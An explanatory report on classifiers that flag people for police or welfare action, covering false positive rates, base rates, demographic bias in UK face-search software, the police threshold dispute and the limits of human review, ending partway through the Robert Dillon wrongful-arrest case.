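# Classifiers that flag people for serious consequences: error rates, demographic bias and human review

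## How a classifier flags people and what its error rates mean

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, such as "match" and "no match" or "high risk" and "low risk". Machine-learning classifiers learn the sorting rule from examples. Police forces use them to find suspects in photographs, immigration offices to check voices and accents, and welfare agencies to choose whom to investigate for fraud. Universities use them to spot essays that a chatbot may have written, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. In each setting the classifier flags some people, meaning that it marks them for further action such as a stop, an investigation, a refusal or sometimes detention.

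Classifiers flag some people who did nothing. How often this happens is harder to state than it seems, because a system can have an error rate of 5% and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Both figures can be accurate because they measure different things. A person facing arrest or expulsion usually cares more about the share of flags that are wrong, which vendors and agencies quote less often than the error rate.

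### From a face, a voice or a file to a flag

According to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, face recognition software finds the face in an image, converts its features into a numerical template, and compares that template with others to produce a similarity score. Voice systems similarly compare a recording of a speaker with another speaker or with the typical sounds of a language or dialect. A detector of AI-written text computes statistics from the words, such as how easily a language model could have predicted each one.

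A model that works from a case file typically combines details about the person into a number or a category. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives two examples. From 2017, police in Durham, England, used a tool called HART that classified suspects as being at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used data such as age, education and work history to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help each person got.

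A similarity score means little unless we know how often two strangers would score as high. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition algorithms, compared results on two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2025 gave the pair 0.41, which was a strong match because two strangers score that high fewer than five times in ten million comparisons. An algorithm from 2014 gave the pair 0.56, which was a failure because two strangers score that high about twice in a thousand comparisons. A similarity score is also not a probability, so 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the two faces belong to one person.

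A threshold turns the score into a flag. It is the cut-off above which the system reports a match or a high risk, and as Grother put it, the system's owner sets it to implement a policy. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) shows what the choice costs. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the search software behind the Police National Database on about 180,000 photographs, with these results:

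| Threshold | Right person returned, per 1,000 searches for someone in the database | Stranger returned, per 1,000 searches for someone not in the database |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds fewer than one extra person in a hundred and makes a false candidate twelve times as likely. A low threshold helps the police but puts other people in the database at greater risk of being wrongly flagged, so the setting has unsurprisingly been disputed in British policing. The test photographs were mostly good ones of volunteers, and blurred stills from security cameras would need a separate test.

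Some systems use no threshold. An investigator can ask for the eight closest faces, for example, and get eight faces whether or not the suspect is among them. If the suspect is absent, every candidate is wrong, so Grother gives the algorithm's false alarm rate in that case as 100%. In an intermediate arrangement that Grother described, when a search at a high threshold returns nothing, the operator can lower the threshold until two "leads" appear. That may be sensible detective work, but these leads are weaker matches than the original threshold would have allowed.

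### Error rates and the base rate

Checking whether a flag is correct requires the ground truth, meaning independent facts about whether the person really is the suspect, the fraudster or the author of the essay. A false positive is a flag on someone who is not what the system is meant to detect. Four quantities describe how a system performs against the ground truth.

- The true positive rate is the share of the people it should flag that it does flag.
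- The false positive rate is the share of the people it should not flag that it flags anyway.
- Precision is the share of flagged people whom it flagged correctly.
- The base rate is the share of the screened population that really is what the system is looking for.

Suppose an agency screens 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are guilty, a base rate of 1%. The system correctly flags 90% of the guilty, or 900 people, and wrongly flags 5% of the 99,000 innocent, or 4,950 people. Of the 5,850 people flagged, 900 are guilty, so the system's precision is about 15%.

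Nothing has malfunctioned here. The innocent outnumber the guilty by 99 to 1, so a small share of them is still a large crowd. The general formula is:

precision = (true positive rate × base rate) ÷ [(true positive rate × base rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

The same calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. Before the flag, the odds of guilt are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies them by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, here 90 ÷ 5, or 18. The new odds are 18 to 99, which is again about 15%. A flag from this system makes guilt many times more likely, but the flagged person is still probably innocent.

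Cutting the false positive rate to 1% reduces the false flags to 990. The correct flags stay at 900, so precision rises to about 48%, which means slightly more than half of the people flagged are still innocent. Precision depends just as much on the base rate. With the original 5% false positive rate, precision would be 67% if 10,000 of the 100,000 people were guilty, and under 2% if only 100 were. An agency that tests a tool on a sample with many known offenders and then runs it on the general public should expect much lower precision than it measured in the trial.

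Suppose the same system screens two groups of 100,000 people, each with 1,000 guilty members, and its false positive rate is 5% in group A and 1% in group B. This difference in error rates between groups is called a demographic differential. An innocent member of group A is five times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of group B, and group A receives 83% of the 5,940 false flags. A flagged member of group A is guilty 15% of the time, compared with 48% for group B. Pooling the groups gives a false positive rate of 3% and a precision of 23%, which are not accurate for either group.

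A classifier with equal error rates across groups can still differ in precision, the share of flagged people who are guilty. Suppose 1% of one group and 10% of another are guilty, and a system flags 90% of the guilty and 5% of the innocent in both. Its precision is 15% in the first group and 67% in the second. This kind of difference is the source of the conflict between definitions of fairness in American court risk scores.

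These calculations assume that the ground truth is known, and outside a laboratory it often isn't. The National Physical Laboratory could count errors because it had photographed 401 volunteers and knew who was in each picture. An agency in the field usually follows up only the people it flagged, so it can estimate precision but not how many guilty people it missed. The follow-up also has to produce new evidence, such as an alibi or a fingerprint. An officer who looks at the same two photographs and agrees with the software has supplied a second opinion, which is weaker evidence. Even test data contain mistakes. In a set of 12 million police photographs, Grother traced some apparent false matches to one person filed under two identities.

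### Searching a whole database

At a passport gate, software compares a traveller's face with one photograph. A one-to-many search compares a face or voice with every one in a database and returns the closest candidates, so the software has many chances to be wrong in each search.

An algorithm that falsely matches two strangers once in a million comparisons is very good for a passport gate. If police use it to search a database of 19 million photographs, it will match 19 strangers on average. That database size is realistic, since Britain's Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST. If the wanted person is in the database and the search finds him, he is one of about twenty candidates; otherwise, all the candidates are strangers.

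The calculation assumes that every pair of strangers has the same one-in-a-million chance of a false match. If the comparisons are also independent, the chance that a search returns at least one stranger is 1 − (1 − f)^N, where f is the false match rate and N is the number of photographs. When N × f is far below 1, this is close to N × f. In Grother's example, a casino checks visitors against a list of 500 known cheats, using an algorithm with the same false match rate. Each innocent visitor then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match, which makes five false matches a day if the casino has 10,000 daily visitors.

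The usual remedy is to raise the threshold as the database grows. For a search of 19 million photographs to have the same 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match as the casino's, the false match rate would have to fall to about one in 38 billion. With a higher threshold, the system misses more of the people the police want to find, as the table above showed.

Not all real algorithms follow this model. Grother noted that some keep the chance of a false match per search roughly constant as the database grows. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that some search algorithms do more than run N separate comparisons and sort the results, so the formula does not apply to them and their searches must be tested directly. The figure of 19 strangers is best read as a warning about scale rather than a forecast for any particular police system.

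### What to divide by

In the casino, the error rate is one in a million per comparison and one in 2,000 per visitor, and the manager sees five a day. These are the same errors. Anyone who quotes an error rate has chosen a denominator, and the choice can make a system look nearly perfect or nearly useless. For the screening example, the options come out like this:

| False flags as a share of | 5% false positive rate | 1% false positive rate |
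|---|---|---|
| All people screened (100,000) | 4.95% | 0.99% |
| Innocent people (99,000) | 5% | 1% |
| Flags raised (5,850 or 1,890) | 85% | 52% |

When few of the people screened are guilty, those wrongly flagged make up almost the same share of everyone screened as of the innocent, but a much larger share of everyone flagged. Overall accuracy is the most flattering measure. The system with the 5% rate classifies about 95% of people correctly, but a system that flagged nobody would be correct for about 99%, because only about 1% are guilty.

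London's Metropolitan Police use live facial recognition cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. In 2024–25 the cameras raised 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were true and ten were false. POST gives the false positive rate as 0.0003%, but ten out of 2,077 is about 0.5%, some 1,600 times higher. POST's figure makes sense only if it is a share of all faces scanned, which would be roughly three million.

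The system does well on both measures here. Precision was above 99%, even though fewer than one face in a thousand produced a true alert, because the false positive rate was only a few per million. Mass screening for a rare target can therefore be precise, but it needs a false positive rate far below the 1% or 5% that might sound acceptable.

Precision is the figure needed to decide what to do about a flagged person. Deciding whether to screen a population at all also requires knowing how many innocent people are flagged and who they are.

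### Where differences between groups come from

Unbalanced training data are a common cause of higher error rates for some groups. A program trained on few faces, voices or texts from one group may be poor at telling that group's members apart. NIST lists this under-representation as one way false positives can arise even with good photographs. Grother observed that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

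Poor images and recordings mostly cause misses, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin or nobody adjusts it for a very tall or short person. Very small images can also raise the scores of strangers.

A classifier trained on biased labels reproduces the bias of past investigations. If investigators mostly looked for fraud in certain households, most of the confirmed cases will come from those households. The same problem arises with the Dutch welfare scores discussed later.

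Uneven databases expose some groups to more false matches simply because more of their members are there to match.

The effects of these causes multiply. In a worked example from Grother, a database holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The false match rate is one in 100,000 within the smaller group and one in ten million within the larger, and members of different groups never match. After 1,000 searches for people from each group, none of whom are in the database, the expected result is 200 false positives in the smaller group and 8 in the larger, so a fifth of the database accounts for 96% of the errors.

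The gap between those two rates is plausible. At the same threshold, a 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics falsely matched Polish men aged 20 to 35 with one another about once in 16,000 comparisons, and Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72. These figures are two extremes from one algorithm. When NIST published its 2019 tests, it stressed that algorithms differ, that the most equitable were also among the most accurate, and that false positives in one-to-many searches need particular attention because they could lead to false accusations.

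Who bears the software's errors in use also depends on who gets searched, so a test of the software alone cannot show who will bear them. The National Physical Laboratory examined the top-ranked wrong candidates from one algorithm at a threshold of 0.70. With equal numbers of search photographs from each ethnic group and sex, 37% of those candidates were Black women and 4% were white men. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match police arrest figures, 9% were Black women and 29% were white men.

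### The people who handle the flag

Agencies that use these systems usually reply that a person makes the final decision. That can describe three quite different jobs.

In one form of human review, a person decides after seeing the flag. A police officer compares the two photographs, or a caseworker reads the file, before anything happens to the person flagged. The reviewer is a human in the loop if the process cannot continue without their approval. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare this role to a gate and contrast it with a switch, where the system acts by default and a supervisor may step in to stop it. If an overworked official does nothing, no letters go out to flagged people under the gate arrangement, but all of them go out under the switch arrangement.

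In a review on appeal, a tribunal or university panel looks at the case after the decision, generally because the person affected has complained. By then the arrest or refusal has taken effect, and people who lack money, time or knowledge of the process may never appeal.

Staff can also monitor the system as a whole. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes correcting single outputs in real time from checking compliance with laws and contracts, and both from "systemic" oversight, in which staff review aggregate results and retrain or redesign the system. A demographic differential shows up only in aggregate, because an officer who sees one file will take a false flag on a Black woman for a single mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which calls this position "over the loop", notes that it scales well but detects harm to individuals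 late.

These jobs protect people only if whoever holds them can act. Polish job-centre advisers had formal authority to override the category the computer assigned. But according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

Even advisers with time and authority might show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Romeo and Conti's review of 35 studies, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), distinguishes two kinds of error that result. People make errors of commission when they act on a wrong recommendation without verifying it, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the system raised no alert. Earlier reviews summarised in the paper found the bias stronger under heavy workload and time pressure,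 and when the output is hard to check. Greater accuracy can make the bias worse, since people stop checking a system that is nearly always right. Explanations of the output often fail to help. Some users instead reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

Agreement between officials and software is weak evidence of automation bias. The EDPS calls Durham police's HART tool a classic case because officers frequently followed its recommendations, but officers would also follow a tool that was usually right. Cases where the software was wrong are more informative. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was incorrect, regardless of their experience.

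The screening example shows how much the reviewer's decisions matter. A reviewer who clears four out of five of the 4,950 false flags, and wrongly clears none of the guilty, leaves 990 innocent people and 900 guilty ones flagged. This is the same result as using the classifier with a 1% false positive rate. A reviewer who approves every flag leaves precision at 15%, though an official has now signed off on each case. A reviewer who sees only the flagged files cannot catch the 100 guilty people the system missed.

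## Face recognition in British policing

British police use face recognition mainly after a crime, to search a database for the person in a photograph. Their rules require two people to check a match before anyone acts on it. Police also run live cameras in public places, and some officers can photograph a person in the street and check the picture on a phone. Database searches produce far more possible matches than live cameras do, and a person who is wrongly matched in a search may never find out.

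### Searching the Police National Database

The Police National Database pools intelligence from all 43 police forces in England and Wales, from the Scottish and Northern Irish services, and from bodies such as the National Crime Agency. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the database's face search traces the database's origins to the murder of two schoolgirls in Soham in 2002, after which an inquiry recommended a national view of the information that local forces held. The database went live in 2011, and the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, added face search in 2013. Users can now search about 19 million custody images. Police take these photographs of people they detain at a police station, so a person's image in the database shows only that the police once detained them.

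A search starts with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person that may come from a security camera, phone, dashcam, doorbell or social media. Cognitec software compares it with the custody images and lists the closest candidates. A trained operator reviews them and passes any apparent match to the investigating officer, who checks it again and weighs it with the rest of the case. Police rules treat the result as intelligence, not evidence, and officers must find something else that connects the person to the crime before they act on it.

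Such searches have become routine. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reported more than half a million between 2018 and 2024. Forces now run about 25,000 a month. In 2025, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) urged forces to "fully exploit" the technique and to run any images through the available databases before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

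In the year to 31 March 2026, police ran 291,341 searches of this kind, and 74% returned at least one possible match. CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, attributes these figures to the inspectorate in its article *Facial recognition technology* (2026). A possible match is any face that the software returned, so the 74% does not measure how often the search found the right person.

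The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found 81 positive results in 4,006 searches, or about 2%. The Police National Database produced 57 of them, and a separate database of child-abuse images produced 24. The Scottish searches are a different set from the 291,341, and officers may not record every useful lead. Even so, the gap between 2% and 74% is so large that most lists of candidates probably produce no useful lead, though someone still has to check the faces on them and rule them out.

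### What the laboratory measured

In December 2025 the Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory test whose overall results appear in the table of thresholds above. The 401 volunteers came from acting and extras agencies, except those under 18, who came from the police cadets. The laboratory mixed their photographs with about 180,000 custody images of some 116,000 people, supplied by the Metropolitan Police. It designed this filler set to have about 30,000 images from each of six groups: Asian, Black and white women, and Asian, Black and white men.

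The laboratory then ran two sets of searches. In the first set, of 3,513 searches, the database held another photograph of the person in the probe image. In the second, of 3,914, the laboratory had removed the matching photograph, so any candidate returned was a different person. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches in the second set that returned at least one candidate above the threshold. Because it is a rate per search, it does not give the chance that a particular person in the database will be returned as a candidate, which also depends on how many searches the police run and whom they are looking for.

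When the right person was in the database, the software was superb. With no threshold at all, it put the correct photograph first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The trouble comes when the right person is absent, and then it depends heavily on who is in the probe image:

| Person in the probe image | Right person returned at 0.90 | Stranger returned at 0.85 | Stranger returned at 0.80 | Stranger returned at 0.70 |
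|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 96.9% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| White women | 92.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the algorithm's false positive identification rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Among Black subjects, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. The overall rate for Black subjects therefore overstates the risk to Black men, and a single rate for all women would hide the fact that white women face almost none. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those aged 42 and over (0.1%).

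These errors affect people in the database, not the person in the probe image. If police search for an unknown Black woman who isn't in the database, the software may return another Black woman whom the police once detained. The laboratory found that most candidates belonged to the same group as the person in the probe image, so when searches for one group have a high error rate, the people wrongly returned are mainly other members of that group.

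These figures are imprecise because the volunteers included only 60 Black women, and several photographs of the same woman are not independent tests. The standard error on the 9.9% is 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate for similar volunteers could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. The rate for white women is based on a handful of errors at most. Wilding and Boffey's statement that Black women had almost 100 times as many false positives as white women is arithmetically correct, but the true ratio could easily be half or double that. There is no doubt that a large difference exists. The laboratory calculated that chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one between Black women and Black men less than once in a thousand tests.

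At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives, but it missed more of the people it should have found. It returned the correct match in 91.9% of searches overall, finding 97.9% of Asian subjects, 91.3% of white subjects and 86.9% of Black subjects. Most people would consider a miss less harmful than a false positive because it does not put an innocent person under suspicion, but a miss can still harm a victim by leaving their attacker unidentified.

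The setting between the two, 0.85, looks best on these photographs. At that setting the software found the right person in 97.4% of searches and returned a stranger in 0.2%, and the differences in false positives between groups were not statistically significant. By raising the setting from 0.80 to 0.85, the police would lose fewer than two correct matches in a hundred and avoid more than 90% of the false ones.

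### From the test to real searches

Police usually search with worse photographs than those used in the test. The volunteers' pictures were in focus, with faces fully in view and eyes about 200 pixels apart. A still from a shop's security camera may show a small, blurred face from above. The National Physical Laboratory warned that scores vary with image quality and that users may have to adjust the threshold. The police's best argument for a lower threshold is that a true match from a poor still could well score below 0.85, in which case they would not get the test's attractive trade-off in practice.

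The real database is also about a hundred times as large as the test database, and it is not demographically balanced. If custody images follow the arrest figures that the laboratory used, in which Black women make up about 1% of the total and white men 69%, the real database would hold about 190,000 photographs of Black women and 13 million of white men. A search for a Black woman would run against roughly six times as many Black women as in the test, and a search for a white man against more than 400 times as many white men. If false matches increase in proportion to the number of comparisons, which is not true of every algorithm, the real rates are higher than the laboratory's for everybody, and white men lose much of their advantage. This estimate is rough, but it is a reason not to apply the laboratory's percentages directly to police work.

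The laboratory tested only the software and excluded any correction by the operator or the investigating officer. Its error rates therefore describe the candidates that reach the operator, not the people whom police go on to question. This evidence does not show how many errors the human checks remove.

### The dispute over the threshold

The police had known about the bias for more than a year when the laboratory's figures came out. This account comes mostly from National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained. The NPCC coordinates the police forces.

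The Home Office replaced the search algorithm in 2021. In its own tests the next year, the new algorithm found seven times as many correct matches as the old one, but it produced more false positives for women than for men, and its performance varied by race. The Home Office commissioned an independent test in the winter of 2023. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under.

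The NPCC quickly ordered forces to use a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. It reversed the order a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads". According to the documents, the share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The documents also state that the higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias" by race, age and sex, but describe its effect on operations as significantly negative.

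Of every 100 searches, 56 returned at least one face before the threshold was raised and 14 did afterwards, so the higher threshold emptied 42 lists. If almost every true match survived the change, as in the laboratory at 0.85, then nearly all of those 42 lists had contained only strangers, and the forces were complaining about losing false leads. But if police photographs are much worse than the laboratory's, many of the 42 lists may have included the right person, in which case criminals went unidentified because of the change.

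The percentages don't show which of these two accounts is right, because they include potential matches whether or not they are correct. A force could have found out by following up a few hundred of the lost leads. In the passages that Wilding and Boffey quote, the forces argued only from the number of leads. That number is a poor basis for choosing a threshold, because it always rises as the threshold falls, and at a threshold of zero every search would produce a lead.

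Pete Fussey, an academic who once independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raises the question of whether the technology is useful only to those who accept its biases. That seems slightly too strong, because the trade-off in the NPCC's figures is between the numbers of leads and errors. A low threshold would still flag innocent people if the software's error rates were the same for every group. But the rates were unequal, so the forces were recovering their leads with a threshold that wrongly flagged mostly women, young people and ethnic minorities.

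The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. However, the Home Office wrote that at the operational setting the software finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, that figure is 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80, higher at lower thresholds, and only 97.4% at 0.85. The police therefore probably use a threshold of 0.80 or below. At 0.80, one in ten test searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned someone else, and at lower thresholds the share was much higher. The Home Office understated this when it described a higher chance of error for some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". The inspectorate's figure of 74% also suggests a low threshold, although it may include searches of other databases.

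Police forces that wanted more leads took part in the decision about the threshold, but few outsiders had a chance to object. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law and might have spoken for the people in the database, did not know the decision was being made. Ministers heard of the bias in October 2024, according to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, and the Home Office had the laboratory's final report in April 2025. The ICO heard only in late November 2025, although it was in regular contact with the Home Office about such matters, and the public found out in December. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing" that nobody had mentioned the bias earlier.

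### Whether the human checks work

In defence of the software, a Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that people are involved at every step and that officers take no action until trained staff have carefully reviewed the results. The Home Office added that these safeguards had existed long before the laboratory's report, and that police had reissued the training and guidance to remind everyone of them.

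There is a serious argument for a low match threshold. An operator who rejects a wrong candidate corrects the software's mistake before it does much harm, and an investigator who checks where the person was on the day should catch most of the errors the operator misses. If both do their jobs, a low threshold gives them more faces to check, and the police find more criminals. The NPCC's documents offer some support, since forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. But that record covers only arrests that a force had recognised as mistaken and reported. As Wilding and Boffey point out, it leaves out people whom officers questioned and then let go, and nobody knows how many there were.

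The argument also depends on the people checking the search results understanding what those results are. In November 2026 HMICFRS reported on how forces were using the searches, after the government had asked it to examine, among other things, whether the bias had affected anyone. Inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a result was intelligence rather than evidence, or that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it. Some also did not always make enough enquiries before acting on a possible match, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's account. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the search that they took what the inspectors called "inappropriate investigative action".

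These failures occurred at the last check before an innocent person is affected. The operators receive specific training in comparing faces, but the investigators may handle such a match only occasionally, and a colleague has already confirmed it before they see it. They can easily mistake a software suggestion, backed by an operator's opinion that the faces look alike, for a definite identification. American police have wrongfully arrested people after making this kind of mistake.

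A second look at the same photographs is also less independent than it appears. The software picks candidates who resemble the person in the probe image, so a false match from a database of 19 million is likely to be a very good lookalike, and the resemblance may mislead both the operator and the investigator. The rule that officers must corroborate a match with evidence that does not depend on the face is therefore a stronger safeguard than the rule that two people must look at it, but inspectors found that corroboration was missing.

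Inspectors also saw users upload blurred pictures and pictures of several faces. Such images make a reliable match less likely and are well outside the conditions of the laboratory's test. Forces still had some custody images they should have deleted, so the people in them were still at risk of a false match.

Poor records make all of this harder to detect. According to CaraComp, the inspectorate found that police do not always log face searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch made the same complaint to the Guardian. The missing records also weaken the NPCC's statement that forces had reported no wrongful arrests, because a force cannot trace an arrest to a face search that nobody logged.

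The ICO found similar weaknesses when it audited police forces. Its audit of Leicestershire Police covered database searches because the force was not using live cameras at the time, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). In the overall results, which came later, the ICO said forces met expected standards in some areas but that "compliance remains inconsistent overall", as quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The ICO wanted clearer senior responsibility, better training, staff who understood their roles, and proper records of where images came from and who received them. The ICO and the inspectorate reached similar conclusions separately, so the problems are unlikely to be confined to a few careless detectives.

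If 74% of 291,341 searches returned a face, operators had about 216,000 lists to go through in a year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the operator and the investigator between them wrongly accepted a stranger in one list out of every thousand. Even that low error rate would put about 216 innocent people a year under investigation. The inspectorate's warnings are about a risk and a small number of bad cases, and Bot Mutiny's summary gives no count of the people affected, so the real number may well be lower, but it may also be a good deal higher.

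In response to the report, Fussey noted that the law already requires meaningful human scrutiny, which investigators do not provide when they take the computer's suggestion at face value. Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the NPCC, was pleased that the inspectors had recognised the technology's "exciting possibilities". The inspectors favour the technology and had pressed forces to use it more only a year earlier, which makes their criticism harder to dismiss. They also said that legislation had not kept up and that no comprehensive legal framework governs the searches. The government had promised one a week earlier, with a new independent oversight body, in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

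### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has also responded by buying better software, an algorithm from the company Idemia, for a new national face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory has tested that algorithm too. In December 2025 the Home Office planned an operational trial for early 2026 and expected the algorithm to come into use that year. The inspectors who reported in November 2026 still described an algorithm that was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

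A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia results makes a narrower claim, that the algorithm is highly accurate and shows no significant variation between groups at certain settings. The old algorithm also had a setting, 0.85, at which false positives did not differ significantly between groups. The police used that setting for about a month in 2024 before giving it up, so they did not need to wait for a new supplier to get a fairer system.

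The success of the Idemia algorithm will depend mainly on how many leads it returns at its fair settings when the probe images are poor. If it returns plenty, nobody will have a reason to lower the threshold, and the old conflict will disappear. Forces are likely to make the same complaint as before if it returns few, and they could succeed, because the Home Office allows policing to consider changes to the national settings "as a matter of operational policy".

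A finding of "no statistically significant" difference means that the test could not distinguish the difference between the groups' error rates from chance, and a test with only a few dozen people in each group will miss moderate differences. A system that is accurate overall can still have unequal error rates. CaraComp cites research covered by the Federation of American Scientists in which the best-performing system of March 2025 falsely matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. Such a ratio may matter little if both rates are tiny, but it may matter a great deal if someone lowers the match threshold enough to raise them substantially.

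### Live cameras

Live face recognition compares many unknown faces with a short watchlist of known ones. POST reports that 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it in March 2026 and that a national rollout is planned.

The published error rates are far lower than those for database searches. The Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts in 2024–25, out of 2,077, work out at about one for every 300,000 faces, using the estimate above that the cameras scanned some three million. Two other deployments have had broadly similar results:

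| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Faces scanned per false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | About 3 million (estimate) | 10 | About 300,000 |
| Western Australia Police, five-month trial | 1,380,882 | 9 | About 153,000 |
| London rail police trial | More than 500,000 | 1 | More than 500,000 |

The Cognitec software, by comparison, returned a stranger in about one in 37 of the laboratory's searches for a person who was not in the database, at a threshold of 0.80. The algorithms and photographs differ, so the two rates do not show which product is better. Much of the difference in error rates comes from the task. A watchlist is far shorter than a database of 19 million, so each face has fewer chances to match a stranger. Police also run the cameras at strict thresholds, because each alert may send officers after a passer-by and a system that was usually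 wrong would soon exhaust them. A false candidate in a database search takes an operator only a few moments at a desk, which may be why police have tolerated many more of them.

A low false alert rate does not make a deployment worthwhile. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reported that the rail police spent £320,000 and made no arrests directly from the technology. Their cameras were the most accurate of the three by the measure in the table, but the least useful. In Western Australia, the police credited the trial with 122 arrests. Its nine wrong alerts were a tiny share of the 1.38 million faces scanned, but if each arrest began with a correct alert, they could be up to 7% of all alerts. Bot Mutiny notes that Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated their error rate.

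None of the three deployments can show whether errors fall equally on different groups, because nine or ten false alerts are too few to measure anything but an extreme imbalance. To find out, a force has to test the algorithm separately, as the laboratory did, or pool results over several years. Essex Police paused its live cameras after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, and the ICO says the force did so before the regulator's audit began.

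The human check is also different here. In Western Australia a person reviewed each alert, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026). Officers can then speak to the person flagged, who may be carrying a bank card or driving licence. This gives them new evidence that a second look at a photograph cannot provide, and it should clear up most mistakes before they become arrests. But officers have to stop the person first, and the check consists largely of that person proving who they are.

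The Metropolitan Police's cameras wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime in London. The officers did not arrest him, but he says they held him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity. Wilding and Boffey reported that he was suing the force as of December 2025. By the system's standards the safeguard worked, because the officers discovered the mistake and let him go. Someone without identification, or less able to stay calm, might have fared worse.

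With operator-initiated face recognition, an officer who is unsure of someone's identity photographs them on a phone and checks the picture against a database, without having to arrest them and take them into custody. Bot Mutiny reports that ethnic minority people made up 24% of those whom South Wales Police officers selected for such checks in 2025, against about 7% of the local population, according to figures released under freedom of information law. The comparison is crude, because the people officers meet on patrol are not a cross-section of residents. But officers choose whom to scan without the algorithm, so even one that was equally accurate for every group would make most of its errors among the groups they scan most.

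## Wrongful arrests and shop bans after face matches in the United States

American police, under much the same rule as British police, must treat a face match as a lead and find other evidence before they arrest anyone. Campaigners have nevertheless counted 15 people whom police arrested after the software picked out the wrong face. In more than half of these cases, police checked the match by showing a witness a set of photographs, and the witness chose the same wrong person.

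### The arrest of Robert Dillon

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, twice asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. Almost ten months later, a sheriff's deputy arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman, at his home in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away.

Most of the detail comes from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed in Dillon's lawsuit. The ACLU is a campaign group that represents Dillon, so this is one side's account. Some of it quotes police records, and some is alleged "upon information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but has not yet proved it.

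The morning after the incident, an officer watched the restaurant's security footage and took two pictures with his phone. The complaint alleges that he photographed the computer screen, that the suspect's face was angled and partly in shadow, and that police searched with these pictures instead of frames from the video file.

A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search and, according to the investigator's notes, reported on 15 December that the photographs had revealed "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. Reason's *ACLU sues after facial recognition falsely identifies Florida man* (2026) also attributes the figure to a police report. The complaint alleges that the sergeant did not warn in the email that the match was only a lead, or say how many other candidates the software had returned.

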